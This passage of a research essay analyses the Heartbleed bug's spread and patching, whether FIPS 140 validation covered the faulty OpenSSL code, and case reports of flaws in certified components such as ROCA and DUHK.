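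The largest sites were vulnerable more often. Durumeric and colleagues gathered company statements, press reports and a scan that a researcher named Al-Bassam ran 22 hours after the disclosure. They found that at least 44 of the top 100 sites had been vulnerable, but found no information about some of the others. Among the 30 most popular HTTPS sites in the United States, they listed 12 as vulnerable (including Google, Yahoo and Netflix), 11 as not vulnerable and 7 as unknown.

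### Machines outside the popular websites

In the random samples of the whole internet, 5.9% of HTTPS servers, or about 2.0 million machines, were still vulnerable on 9 April. Two Kudelski Security bloggers, meatwad and bl4ckt0ts (2014), got a similar result in *Heartbleed* by scanning every public address on four consecutive days. They counted 1.76 million vulnerable machines among the 29.6 million that answered on 10 April, and 1.47 million vulnerable machines on 13 April.

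Robert Graham of Errata Security counted only about 600,000 vulnerable machines, according to SecurityWeek. He found 28 million machines that supported TLS, about as many as the other scans did, so the difference must come mainly from how he tested them. The two larger counts are probably more accurate, since they came from different teams and agree closely.

Ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable machines but only 8.6% of all HTTPS servers. Nine of the ten belonged to hosting or cloud companies. The other belonged to Comcast, an internet provider, and most of its vulnerable machines were Fortinet firewalls. Minotavar Computers had 18.5% of the vulnerable machines.

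Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, among them printers, security cameras, video-conferencing equipment, network storage and a cash-register system for pizza shops. They also found vulnerable firewalls and VPN devices from Cisco, SonicWALL and WatchGuard. By 24 April, embedded devices like these made up more than half of the remaining vulnerable machines, and their owners often had no way to patch them at the time.

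Other services used OpenSSL too. On 10 April, 7.5% of mail servers that offered TLS were vulnerable. In Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, 97% of the relays offered heartbeats and 48% were still vulnerable. Every version of the main Bitcoin software released between May 2012 and April 2014 contained the bug. The only affected version of Android was 4.1.1.

### Who escaped

Microsoft's IIS web server, Exchange mail server and SQL Server database were not vulnerable. IIS ran about 10% of the top million sites. The scan of 9 April found 195 vulnerable sites that appeared to use IIS, but their operators had put another machine in front to handle the encryption. Netcraft thought these front machines probably ran Linux.

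Programs that used a different TLS library were also not vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues listed GnuTLS, NSS, Bouncy Castle, PolarSSL, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL as libraries that either discarded the malformed request or did not support heartbeats. The 55% of the top million sites that had no HTTPS were also safe from the bug, though anyone on the network path could read their traffic.

Many sites were safe because they ran an old version of OpenSSL. About two-thirds of the sites in the SSL Pulse survey supported neither TLS 1.1 nor 1.2, and most of those that used OpenSSL had a release from before the heartbeat code was added. Operators who had upgraded OpenSSL to get TLS 1.1 and 1.2 also got the bug.

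OpenSSL's popularity suggests how much the old versions mattered. Libraries choose the prime numbers for RSA keys, a common kind of public key, in slightly different ways. *Measuring Popularity of Cryptographic Libraries in Internet-Wide Scans* (Nemec, Klinec and colleagues, 2017) used the resulting patterns to estimate which libraries had generated the keys in large collections. OpenSSL accounted for more than 84% of the TLS keys on the top million domains, and its share had risen steadily in data going back to 2010. Simulations put the expected error at about one percentage point.

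OpenSSL's share in 2014 would have been lower, but probably still well above the share of vulnerable sites, so many sites that escaped must have been running OpenSSL too. This matters for the claim that concentration explains the damage, because most popular sites depended on the same library but ran different versions, so the bug did not affect all of them.

### How quickly operators patched

Only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed 22 hours after its disclosure, and none of the top 500 were vulnerable after 48 hours. Among HTTPS sites in the top million, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June. Most of the drop came in the first two weeks, after which patching nearly stopped.

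The share of HTTPS servers across the whole internet that were vulnerable fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same period. It dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day in late April, mainly because Minotavar Computers and a few other hosting companies patched their machines.

Graham's later scans also show that patching stalled. Gizmodo reported that he found 318,239 vulnerable machines in May, about half of his April count, and 309,197 in June. But in May he could see only 22 million machines that supported TLS, down from 28 million. He suspected that firewalls were blocking his test as an attack, so some of the drop from April to May may have been machines he could no longer reach rather than machines that had been patched.

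Some devices stayed vulnerable for years. Paganini (2017), in *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability*, reported that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 238,000 in November 2015 and about 200,000 in January 2017. Not all of them did much harm. CERT.at (2017), Austria's computer emergency response team, found that about half of the vulnerable Austrian web domains were on a single server for unused domains, and most of the rest were on a server that only displayed for-sale notices.

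Durumeric and colleagues compared the response to Heartbleed with the response to a flaw discovered in 2008 in the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL. That version had been generating keys from only a few hundred thousand possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Operators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than they had fixed the Debian flaw, but they were slower to replace their TLS certificates. Operators affected by the Debian flaw knew that their keys were weak, whereas those affected by Heartbleed knew only that their keys might have been stolen.

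### Replacing the keys

OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeat messages, so server operators could not tell from their own records whether anyone had stolen a key. Durumeric and colleagues looked for attacks in recorded traffic from three research networks and a decoy server in Amazon's cloud. They found no attempts before the disclosure, but the recordings covered only certain months. The first attempt came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. In April they saw 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, many of them from public services that let people test websites. Seven attackers succeeded against a total of 12 machines.

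A careful operator therefore had to patch the server, get a new TLS certificate with a new private key, and have the issuer revoke the old certificate so that browsers would reject it. Without the last step, a thief who had the old key could keep impersonating the site until the old certificate expired.

Few operators patched their servers, replaced their certificates with new keys, and revoked the old certificates. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% of the machines had been patched a month later, but only 10% of the sites had replaced their TLS certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate.

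Zhang and colleagues reported a somewhat better response, using weekly internet scans from October 2013 to April 2014 to see when sites changed their TLS certificates. Sites also replace certificates for routine reasons, so the researchers attributed a replacement to Heartbleed only if the old certificate had more than 60 days left and the site did not replace its certificates often. By 30 April, operators had replaced 26.7% of the 107,712 TLS certificates that vulnerable servers had used, and had revoked fewer than 13%. Only 4.1% of the replacements attributed to Heartbleed kept the old key.

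The two studies' results differ mostly because they counted different operators. Durumeric and colleagues followed sites that had failed to patch in the first two days, while Zhang and colleagues also included sites that had patched sooner. Operators who patched sooner probably replaced their certificates sooner too. Both groups found that most operators who fixed the software had not replaced their certificates.

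Part of the explanation is that revoking and replacing certificates took human effort. The number of domains revoking certificates fell on each of the first three weekends after the disclosure. Revocation could also be expensive. Browsers download issuers' lists of revoked certificates, and Cloudflare estimated that revoking all its customers' certificates would generate traffic costing about $400,000 a month. StartCom, which issued free certificates, continued to charge for revoking them. A fifth of the certificates that operators had replaced but never revoked would stay valid for two years or more.

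### Emailing the operators

Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether telling operators about their vulnerable machines would help. They started from the full scan of 24 April and left out embedded devices and machines on two large networks whose owners did not manage the machines directly. This left about 150,000 machines, and they looked up the address for reporting abuse on each one's network.

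The researchers divided the contacts at random into two groups. One group received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. The other received the same email on 7 May and served as the comparison group until then. The researchers scanned the machines every eight hours and counted a contact as responding if at least one machine on its list was patched.

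After a day, 20.6% of the first group had started patching, compared with 10.8% of the second group, which had not yet been emailed. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, a difference of 12.7 percentage points, which the study reports as a 47% increase. The second group caught up once it got its email, and within a couple of weeks about 57% of each group had responded.

The measure is generous, since an operator with 500 vulnerable machines counted as responding after fixing one. But the assignment was random, so the email very likely caused the difference. More than three-quarters of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those had done some patching after three weeks.

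Seventeen of the people who replied also filled in a short survey. All of them already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it. Their most common explanations were that they did not control the affected machines or that their own scans must have missed them. Seventeen volunteers are too few to represent everyone, but their answers suggest that operators needed a list of their affected machines more than another warning.

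### The OpenSSL flaw of 2022

In October 2022 the OpenSSL project announced that it would soon fix a critical vulnerability. The internet-scanning company Censys compared the warning with Heartbleed, which it called the last bug of that severity in OpenSSL. The flaw, CVE-2022-3602, was in code that checks TLS certificates. A specially made email address in a certificate could cause the code to write four bytes past the end of its allotted memory, which might let an attacker run programs on the machine.

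OpenSSL lowered the rating from critical to high on 1 November, the day it published the fix (*CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602*, 2022). Organisations that had received early notice reported that the four bytes landed harmlessly on some Linux systems, and that many platforms would stop the attack by crashing the program.

The flaw affected only OpenSSL 3.0.0 to 3.0.6, and version 3.0 had come out in September 2021. Censys' *Critical Vulnerability in OpenSSL!* (2022) counted machines running version 3.0 or later. Some servers, including many that use Apache, send their OpenSSL version to visitors. On 30 October, 1,793,111 machines did so, and 7,062 of them, or 0.4%, reported version 3.0 or later. Censys could not see the versions on other servers, so the real number was higher. A few machines reported versions that did not exist.

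Even this small share overstates the danger to servers, because a server was exposed only if it asked visitors for their own TLS certificates, which is rare. Programs that connect to servers were at greater risk, but scans of servers can't count them.

*Critical OpenSSL vulnerability* (2022), by the cloud-security company Wiz, used data from inside customers' systems. It reported that 1.5% of OpenSSL installations were affected, but that over 75% of organisations had at least one affected installation. Wiz said the share of installations was low because only recent Linux distributions, such as Ubuntu 22 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, included OpenSSL 3. Most companies therefore had to search for the flaw, though few had much to fix.

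The comparison with Heartbleed is rough, because Censys counted announced versions while Durumeric and colleagues tested each server, but the gap is very large. At least 24% of popular HTTPS sites had the 2014 bug, and after two days of patching about 6% of all HTTPS servers still did. OpenSSL was probably no less dominant in 2022. But version 3.0 had been available for only about 14 months, compared with 25 for 1.0.1, and Heartbleed's code was active by default on every server that had it. A shared library can therefore contain a serious flaw without causing an internet-wide emergency if most users have not yet adopted the faulty version.

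*OpenSSL Global Footprint*, which presents scan data from the security-ratings company Bitsight, lists 236 OpenSSL versions still in use. The most common is 1.0.2k, from a series that began in 2015, with about 192,000 observations. Version 1.0.1e, which was released with the Heartbleed bug, still appears about 15,000 times. That does not prove those machines are vulnerable, because suppliers often fix a bug without changing the version number. Old versions lack the bugs introduced in the newest releases but keep their existing ones unless somebody patches them.

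### Why operators had OpenSSL

A scan can show which software a server runs, but not why. Many operators probably never chose OpenSSL. They installed Apache, whose HTTPS module is an interface to OpenSSL, or a Linux distribution that included it. OpenSSL's developers did not know much more about their users. When people asked in 2022 how many servers were affected, the project answered that it does not track deployments. Ukrop (2025), speaking at an OpenSSL conference, said that open-source projects do not know, among other things, which vendors use their software, in which products and in which versions. He offered internet scans only as a proxy for this information.

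FIPS 140 probably does not explain why some of the groups were affected. The people who ran Tor relays or Bitcoin software had no federal buyers to satisfy, yet nearly all Tor relays offered heartbeats. Hosting companies with thousands of cheap Apache servers also had little reason to care about FIPS 140.

Makers of firewalls and VPN devices are a harder case, because they sell to government agencies and FIPS 140 may well have influenced their choice of library. The scans identified many of these devices but could not show whether a vendor had chosen OpenSSL for its FIPS certificate, price or features. Durumeric and colleagues surveyed operators about patching and TLS certificates, but not about why their machines ran OpenSSL.

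## Whether the validated code was the code that failed

FIPS 140 could have contributed to Heartbleed if a laboratory tested the faulty code and passed it, or if demand for validated modules led vendors to use OpenSSL and so exposed them to the bug. OpenSSL's own documents show whether a laboratory tested the code. The effect on vendors is harder to trace, and it differed between ordinary websites and companies that sold to the US government.

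### The boundary of module 2.0

The security policy for module 2.0 (certificate 1747) appears in *OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, a page on sec-certs, a website that collects and analyses certification documents. The module's logical boundary encloses a single compiled file, fipscanister.o on Linux and fipscanister.lib on Windows. This file contains ciphers, hashes, signatures, key agreement and random-number generators, and exchanges data only with the program that calls it. OpenSSL had also limited the previous module, version 1.2, to a single file.

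Module 2.0 therefore could not receive heartbeat requests from the network; the code that received them is in libssl. OpenSSLWiki's *Category:FIPS 140* distinguishes the "FIPS Object Module" from the "FIPS Capable OpenSSL Library". The laboratory had tested only the module. The library was an ordinary release, such as 1.0.1, that the user had compiled with an option to call the module.

A program could also switch on FIPS mode, which makes the library use the module's algorithms and refuse unapproved ones. *OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug and FIPS* (2014), a blog post from two days after the disclosure, quotes the Heartbleed website's statement that FIPS mode had no effect on heartbeats. Marquess told the blog that the module was "completely unaffected". He had a stake in saying so, but the module boundary set out in the policy supports his claim.

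The certificate's history is also consistent with the flaw being outside the validated code. The CMVP updated certificate 1747 on 20 December 2013 and did not update it again until 27 June 2014, more than eleven weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed. OpenSSL's log of changes to the security policy that spring and summer covers new platforms and a random-number generator that no longer counted as approved, but has no entries about Heartbleed.

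The narrow boundary also let vendors fix the bug quickly. Upgrading from 1.0.1f to 1.0.1g replaced libssl but left fipscanister.o unchanged, so the certificate still applied. If the bug had been inside the module, vendors would have had to choose between code they knew was faulty and code without a valid certificate until the CMVP approved a fix, which could take months.

All of this applies to OpenSSL's own module and copies of it. Another vendor could have drawn a wider module boundary that included the TLS code, and its laboratory would then have tested a module containing the bug. The laboratory might easily have missed the bug, because its algorithm tests use only well-formed inputs.

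### Why the module did not protect the keys

On 8 April 2014, the day after the disclosure, SafeLogic's founder, Potter (2014), told customers that the flaw was outside the company's module, in the OpenSSL libraries that can call it. He wrote that the flaw had "no FIPS impact" but did affect security. He advised customers to patch any vulnerable OpenSSL immediately, even if they used it with another company's module, and to replace their keys and TLS certificates on the assumption that an attacker already had them. SafeLogic supplied the surrounding OpenSSL code as well as the module, and began new builds within a few hours.

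Potter had a commercial reason to distance his module from the bug. That makes his warning about the keys more credible, because he was telling customers that the product they had bought could not protect them.

The module, fipscanister.o, could not protect the keys because it ran in the same process as the web server, libssl and libcrypto. The operating system stops other programs from reading a process's memory, but it does not stop one part of the process from reading what another part has stored.

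The server loads its private key from a file when it starts and keeps it in memory. For each new connection, it passes the key to the validated code, which computes a signature and returns the result. When the heartbeat code copied 64 KB from the wrong place, the processor treated this as the program reading its own data. So the key could have gone out in the reply even if the signature code had been perfect.

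Visitors' passwords were exposed more directly, because the module decrypts incoming traffic and returns the plain text to the server, which has to hold it in memory to use it. On an established connection, heartbeat replies are encrypted like other traffic, so a server in FIPS mode would have used validated AES code to encrypt the leaked memory before sending it to the attacker.

None of this broke the level 1 rules. OpenSSL's policy lists physical security and mitigation of other attacks as not applicable, and in 2006 Marquess had defended the module by arguing that level 1 does not cover an attacker who can alter software on the same machine. Heartbleed's attackers didn't need to alter anything, but in both cases the rules assumed that the program calling the module could be trusted.

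A hardware module that held the private key and returned only finished signatures would have kept the key out of the server's memory. Passwords, page contents and, usually, the temporary keys for each connection would still have leaked.

### Which versions were exposed

Whether a user of validated OpenSSL code was vulnerable depended on the release around the module.

| OpenSSL release | Validated module | Heartbeat code | Vulnerable |
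|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | Version 1.2 | None | No |
| 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f | Version 2.0 | Faulty, on by default | Yes, unless compiled without heartbeats |
| 1.0.1g and later | Version 2.0 | Corrected | No |

At the time, people confused the FIPS module with the OpenSSL release. In April 2014 Peter Kristolaitis argued on a mailing list for network operators that no affected version of OpenSSL had been certified to any FIPS standard. He named 0.9.8j as the last certified version and supposed that National Security Agency contractors would need something stronger than level 1 anyway. Herrin (2014) quoted him and didn't dispute the versions, but replied that contractors have budgets too and sometimes buy Red Hat Linux off the shelf.

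Kristolaitis was right that no affected release had a certificate, but this didn't help his argument. As OpenSSL explained in its notes on FIPS 140, this was because the library itself is never validated, only the separate component. The same was true of 0.9.8j. Module 2.0 had held a certificate since June 2012 and worked with 1.0.1, so a contractor could meet the federal requirement and still run a vulnerable server. Herrin's point concerns other contractors, who used ordinary commercial software for some of their work whatever the rules required elsewhere.

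Slow validation did protect some users. OpenSSL released the heartbeat code on 14 March 2012, and the CMVP validated module 2.0 on 27 June. For those fifteen weeks, a vendor that needed validated code from OpenSSL had to stay on 0.9.8 with the older module. A vendor that had not moved its product to the new module by April 2014 was still on 0.9.8, which did not contain the heartbeat code.

This may partly explain Route Fifty's remark that the federal government largely avoided serious fallout, but there is no count of agencies or suppliers still on 0.9.8. Any such protection was also luck, because a vendor that adopted module 2.0 promptly, as the CMVP presumably wanted, had to move to the vulnerable release series as well.

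### Why OpenSSL was so widespread

OpenSSL had advantages besides validation, which the common story credits for much of the library's popularity. It was free, and its licence let companies put the code in commercial products without publishing their own source, as long as they credited the project. Most people who set up a web server got it with Apache, Nginx or a Linux distribution, and would have had to do extra work to use anything else.

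NSS, the library that Mozilla uses in Firefox, was also free, and Green's blog post on Cryptography Engineering discussed it alongside OpenSSL as a FIPS-certified library. If people running web servers had mainly wanted a free, validated library, NSS should have been a serious rival. It never came close to OpenSSL on servers, which suggests that OpenSSL's link with Apache and Nginx mattered more than its certificate.

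FIPS 140 also applied to very few of the people who ran those servers, since most were neither federal agencies nor their contractors. The internet-wide scans did not count federal sites separately, so their exact share is unknown, but they can only have been a small part of the top million websites.

Apache and Nginx would still have used OpenSSL if FIPS 140 had never existed, and most of the popular sites that were vulnerable in April 2014 would have been vulnerable anyway. The second claim in the common story therefore looks wrong for ordinary websites.

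The claim is more plausible for companies that sold equipment to the government. A firewall maker usually writes one version of its software and sells it to agencies, banks and dentists. If it chose OpenSSL's module to satisfy the agencies, its other customers would get the same library, even though the FIPS requirement didn't apply to them.

The platform list for certificate 1747 shows that such companies used the module. It includes ArbOS, the operating system of Arbor Networks' traffic-monitoring equipment, along with VMware's Horizon Workspace and specialised systems such as CascadeOS and PexOS. The sec-certs page also links the certificate to later ones for modules from LogRhythm, which sold software for analysing security logs; TippingPoint, which sold network-security equipment and whose module is described as being for OpenSSL; and Cellcrypt, which sold encrypted calling.

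These links need some care because sec-certs generates them automatically, with a warning that they may be wrong, and some certainly are. The page also links OpenSSL's module to about fifteen old certificates numbered between 78 and 105, including one for a ring-sized cryptographic token called an iButton. Those numbers match the platform numbers in OpenSSL's change log, which the program evidently parsed as certificate numbers. The later links are more believable because the modules' names or makers fit.

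From 2012 to April 2014, module 2.0 worked only with OpenSSL 1.0.1, so a supplier that used the module and also used OpenSSL for TLS was running a vulnerable release unless it had compiled the library without heartbeats. This is the best evidence that FIPS 140 spread Heartbleed to anyone. But the certificate gives the platform on which the laboratory tested the module, not how the finished product used it. A product could have called the module only to encrypt stored files, or used another TLS library.

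The list doesn't show why suppliers picked OpenSSL either. OpenSSL wrote its notes partly for vendors that needed a validation to win a large sale, so some clearly chose it for the certificate. Others, such as OpenGear, already used OpenSSL, and validation only gave them a reason to stay with it.

Heartbleed did not drive suppliers away from the module. The numbered entries in the platform list reached 80 in November 2013 and 111 by early 2016. OpenSSL added AcanOS in May 2014, a month after the disclosure, and ArbOS in July. The bug was outside the module and a patch was available, so suppliers had little reason to leave. Changing to another validated module would also have meant rewriting parts of their products.

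### OpenSSL's vulnerabilities since version 3.0

Heartbleed is one bug, and it could have been outside the boundary by chance. OpenSSL's later record gives a larger sample. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists every vulnerability the project has disclosed since it released version 3.0 in September 2021 by CVE number (an identifier from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities), and marks whether each one affects the FIPS module.

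A copy from 25 August 2026 has 87 entries, and one from 10 September has 99. In both, OpenSSL marks nine as affecting the module and one as "maybe". stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, a third-party page that republishes OpenSSL's descriptions, has 17 more from 29 September and 10 November 2026, bringing the total to 116. OpenSSL marks all 17 as not affecting the module.

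| OpenSSL's assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| Affects the FIPS module | 9 |
| Maybe | 1 |
| Does not, because the affected version or processor was never validated | 3 |
| Does not, for other reasons | 103 |

OpenSSL has not applied the labels consistently. One of the nine, CVE-2026-28386, affects only the module in version 3.6, which has no validation. But a bug that appeared only in version 3.0.4 is marked as not affecting the module because that version has no validation. Counting only flaws that reached a validated version leaves eight, or 7% of the total. Adding the "maybe" and the three flaws in unvalidated versions or processors to the original nine gives 13, or 11%. On either count, about nine in ten of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities are in code that the laboratories did not test.

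Both Heartbleed and the flaw behind the 2022 alarm were in code outside the validated module. OpenSSL marks the 2022 flaw, CVE-2022-3602, as not affecting the module, and does the same for a High-severity flaw disclosed on 9 June (OpenSSL, 2026). The newer flaw was in a function that checks signatures on messages in the standard PKCS#7 format. It affected every release series from 1.0.2 to 4.0, so running an old version offered no protection. According to stack.watch, Heartbleed is the only OpenSSL bug on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

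These figures do not show that validation made the module's code safer. Wheeler found that the 2012 module was about a sixth the size of the full library. If the modern module makes up a similar share of the library and vulnerabilities were spread evenly through the code, about 19 of the 116 would be inside it. The actual number is lower, but possibly for reasons other than validation. Protocol code interprets messages from strangers, with lengths and types that an attacker can falsify, whereas an encryption function receives a key and a block of data from its own program. The code for the standard algorithms is also older and changes less.

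The flaw descriptions show that validation helps by limiting which algorithms, curves and parameters the module accepts. Of the 17 newest flaws, 11 are in code for network protocols, certificates or related messages. The other six involve algorithms, curves or parameters that the module does not accept. Two of these are in SM2, a Chinese signature and encryption standard that FIPS 140 does not approve. The module has no SM2 code, so it avoids both flaws. It also has no code for ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used cipher in which OpenSSL fixed a failure to check for forged messages in August 2026.

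The sample is also skewed toward one year. Stack.watch counts 68 OpenSSL vulnerabilities in 2026, more than half of the 116, compared with 18 in 2025. OpenSSL's code can't have become that much worse in a year, so more people must have been looking for flaws, or looking with better tools. OpenSSL credited the June flaw in PKCS#7 to Thai Duong of Calif.io, working with Anthropic's research team and its AI model Claude. If searchers have concentrated on protocol code, the share of flaws outside the module partly reflects where they searched.

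The nine flaws inside the module are mostly minor. Two cause a key check to take a very long time, and two let an attacker learn something about a secret key by timing the module. Only one, from 2026, resembles Heartbleed, in that one of the module's RSA key-exchange functions may return leftover contents of memory when it fails.

Minor flaws inside the boundary can still last longer than serious ones outside it. OpenSSL fixed five of the nine flaws only in releases later than its validated versions, which are 3.0.8, 3.0.9 and 3.1.2. Users who replace the module to get a fix lose the certificate, so OpenSSL gives them workarounds. For a timing flaw in one kind of signature, it advises against using the module for those signatures where an attacker may be running in the same data centre. That advice is hard to follow on rented cloud servers. OpenSSL has submitted version 3.5.4 for validation,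 but it did not fix the two 2026 flaws that affect validated versions until 3.5.6 and 3.5.7. Unless OpenSSL changes what it submitted, the next validated module will contain both.

The delay in validating new versions sometimes helps, as it did in 2012. Users of validated modules never had the faulty code in 3.0.4 or 3.6, because neither version had a certificate. Avoiding the 3.6 flaw brought little benefit, though. According to OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the flaw required a particular kind of processor, an encryption mode that TLS does not use and an unlucky position in memory, and the project rated it Low.

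### The U-Boot flaws of 2026

The same pattern appears in hardware, including the kind of device that would have kept a private key out of Heartbleed's reach. These devices run their own software, which must start safely before their cryptography is useful. Many use U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, the small program that runs when a device is switched on and loads everything else.

U-Boot can check the manufacturer's signature on new software before running it. To do so, it has to read the file, work out which bytes the signature covers, compute their hash, check the signature against the hash, and decide what to run. Cryptographic algorithms do only the hashing and signature check, and ordinary C code does the rest. Until the signature check is complete, an attacker may have written any part of the file.

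In 2026 Binarly, a firmware-security company, published vulnerabilities in the U-Boot code that reads these files and verifies their signatures. *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a blog post by an adviser to Binarly, explains that the cryptography was sound and the flaws were in the handling of data around it. The basic cause of both these flaws and Heartbleed was that the code relied on the sender's description of the data, such as its length or position.

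U-Boot is closer to the validated code than libssl was. The post's dataset of FIPS 140-3 records includes several modules whose security policies disclose U-Boot as part of their firmware or boot process. In some, U-Boot helps verify the firmware before the module runs. An attacker who got past that check could replace the software the laboratory tested.

The records do not show whether any of these products was vulnerable. One policy identifies the bootloader only as CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03. The name shows that the vendor used its own variant of U-Boot, but not which original version it started from, what the vendor changed or whether it added later fixes. The vendor may also have left out the faulty feature or prevented outsiders from supplying firmware.

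The author has a link to Binarly, which gains if buyers worry about firmware, and his argument that certificates reveal little about the shipped code helps to sell analysis of that code. But the security policies are public, and anyone can check that they name U-Boot and omit its history. The post recommends asking the vendor whether anyone has analysed the released firmware or only compared version numbers, and which parts of an update the device authenticates before any other code reads them.

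## Case reports of flaws inside certified components

Laboratories never tested the code that contained Heartbleed, so the bug is weak evidence about the quality of their testing. Flaws inside certified components are better evidence. OpenSSL's own module had one in 2007, and researchers have since found others in identity cards, firewalls, security keys and the chips that protect a laptop's cryptographic keys.

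Some of these products also held a certificate under Common Criteria, a separate international scheme. Its laboratories test a product against a protection profile, which sets out what that kind of product must withstand. The certificate gives an evaluation assurance level (EAL), and a higher number means a more thorough evaluation.

### OpenSSL's random-number generator, 2007

On 7 November 2007, Geoff Lowe of Secure Computing Corporation reported a flaw in the random-number generator of OpenSSL's FIPS module, version 1.1.1, which had received certificate 733 that February. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the generator's output may be able to work out the keys. *When Worlds Collide* (Proffitt, 2007) described the flaw as small but exploitable. OpenSSL's developers wrote a one-line fix in 15 minutes.

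The developers could not release the fix as an ordinary patch. Under FIPS 140-2, each algorithm inside a module had its own algorithm boundary, and the CMVP took much longer to approve changes within one. The developers could work around the security flaw without changing the random number generator's code. But the generator had another bug, in a self-test that the standard requires a module to run continuously on its random output. The developers had known about this bug for some time. It harmed nobody, but it violated the standard, and they could not fix it from outside the boundary. The CMVP required them to correct both bugs together.

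A harmless mistake in a mandatory test delayed the approved fix for a real flaw. Proffitt reported that the usual procedure could take four to six months. Marquess, who told him the story, was more hopeful and wrote on 3 December that approval might take only a couple of weeks. Days later, the CMVP promised to fast-track it.

The team decided not to wait and published the flaw on 29 November, along with the direct fix and the workaround as text files that users could copy into their own source code. The next day the CMVP posted NIST's *Non-Compliance update to Certificate #733* (2007). The CMVP had declared the generator non-compliant, and Marquess considered the whole module revoked because almost every program that encrypts needs random numbers. He also warned vendors to expect the same for other validations based on that code, in the notice that Metzger (2007) forwarded to a cryptography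 mailing list in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*. Proffitt thought dozens of vendors, perhaps hundreds, were affected.

Those vendors lost their validated status because they published the flaw, and would have kept that status if they had stayed quiet. John Weathersby, who ran the Open Source Software Institute, told Proffitt that another vendor had found a bug in a validated open-source product earlier that year and kept it secret for months while the CMVP considered the fix. He didn't name the vendor, so nobody can check the story, but the rules did reward secrecy.

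Neither Marquess nor Proffitt explained why the laboratory had missed the flaw. The laboratory had also passed the faulty self-test, although FIPS 140-2 specifically required that test.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards, 2017

The German chipmaker Infineon supplied many of its security chips with a software library, RSALib, that makers of smartcards, passports and login tokens could use to generate RSA keys. The library was also in some Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which keep a computer's keys away from its operating system. Some of the devices had FIPS 140-2 certificates, and some had Common Criteria certificates at level EAL5+.

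An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes from N has the private key. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime RSALib generated had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a known constant, the product of the first several dozen primes, and only k and a are random. For a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but M takes up 219 of them. That leaves 37 bits for k, and a has only 62, so the library chose from about 2^99 possible primes, far fewer than the 2^256 that the length suggests.

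This structure made vulnerable keys easy to find. If N is the product of two such primes, the remainder after dividing N by M is also a power of 65537. A random 512-bit key has about a 1 in 2^154 chance of passing this test. The test takes microseconds and needs only the public key, so both an attacker and a worried government could quickly check a large directory of keys.

To break a key, the researchers adapted a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith that recovers a whole prime from half of its bits. If they guessed a correctly, they would know p's remainder after division by M, which is equivalent to knowing as many bits of p as M has. There were too many possible values of a to try. But M was much larger than the method needed, so they replaced it with one of its divisors, which left far fewer values to guess.

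Breaking a 1024-bit key took at most 97 days on one processor core, or $76 of rented computing. Breaking a 2048-bit key took at most 141 years on one core, or about $40,000. Splitting the work across 1,000 cores would reduce the 141 years to about 51 days, and on average an attacker would need half the maximum time. The researchers could not practically break keys of 3072 or 4096 bits.

Infineon probably chose this structure for speed, since finding large primes is slow on a smartcard. Designers also build primes from smaller parts to satisfy a FIPS 140-2 requirement about the factors of the numbers next to each prime, though nothing shows that this was Infineon's reason. RSALib's method resembled one published by Joye and Paillier, but theirs picks a new random value where RSALib always used 65537, and it doesn't have the same weakness.

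The certifiers received RSALib only as compiled object files, which may help explain why they missed the flaw. But Nemec and colleagues found it without the source or the compiled code. They generated many keys on the cards and noticed that dividing the primes by small numbers gave an uneven distribution of remainders. A laboratory could have done the same. Checking whether each key worked would not have revealed the flaw, because the keys encrypted and signed correctly.

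Estonia was the best-documented case because it ran a public lookup service for its citizens' keys. Of 130,152 randomly chosen citizens, 71,417 (55%) had vulnerable keys, as did all 4,414 e-residents in the sample. None of the 30,471 keys for the mobile-phone identity system were vulnerable. Estonians used their identity cards to sign documents, file tax forms, manage companies and vote, and an attacker who broke a key could impersonate its owner.

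The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before making it public. They announced it on 16 October and published the full paper two weeks later. By then, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reports, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates. Many smartcards had the library in read-only memory, so nobody could correct it after the cards were issued. Owners could still load keys made elsewhere or switch to another type of key.

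anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began issuing new certificates for them. Officials had found no sign of identity theft. The cost of the attack probably helped, since each card had a 2048-bit key that an attacker had to break separately. Breaking one official's key was within a criminal group's budget, but breaking hundreds of thousands was not.

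### DUHK, 2017

DUHK ("Don't Use Hard-coded Keys") was an attack on the ANSI X9.31 random-number generator. Versions of this generator appeared in US government standards from 1992, and until 1998 it was the only kind approved for FIPS 140. The generator encrypts the current time with a secret key K to get a value I. It then combines I with its stored internal state and encrypts the result to produce the output. To get its next internal state, it combines the output with I and encrypts again.

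The key K never changes, so the generator's security depends on keeping it secret. Kelsey and other cryptographers pointed out in 1998 that an attacker who knows K needs only two successive blocks of output. The attacker guesses the clock times, checks whether they fit both blocks, and can then calculate every later output. But NIST's description of the generator did not explain how a vendor should choose K.

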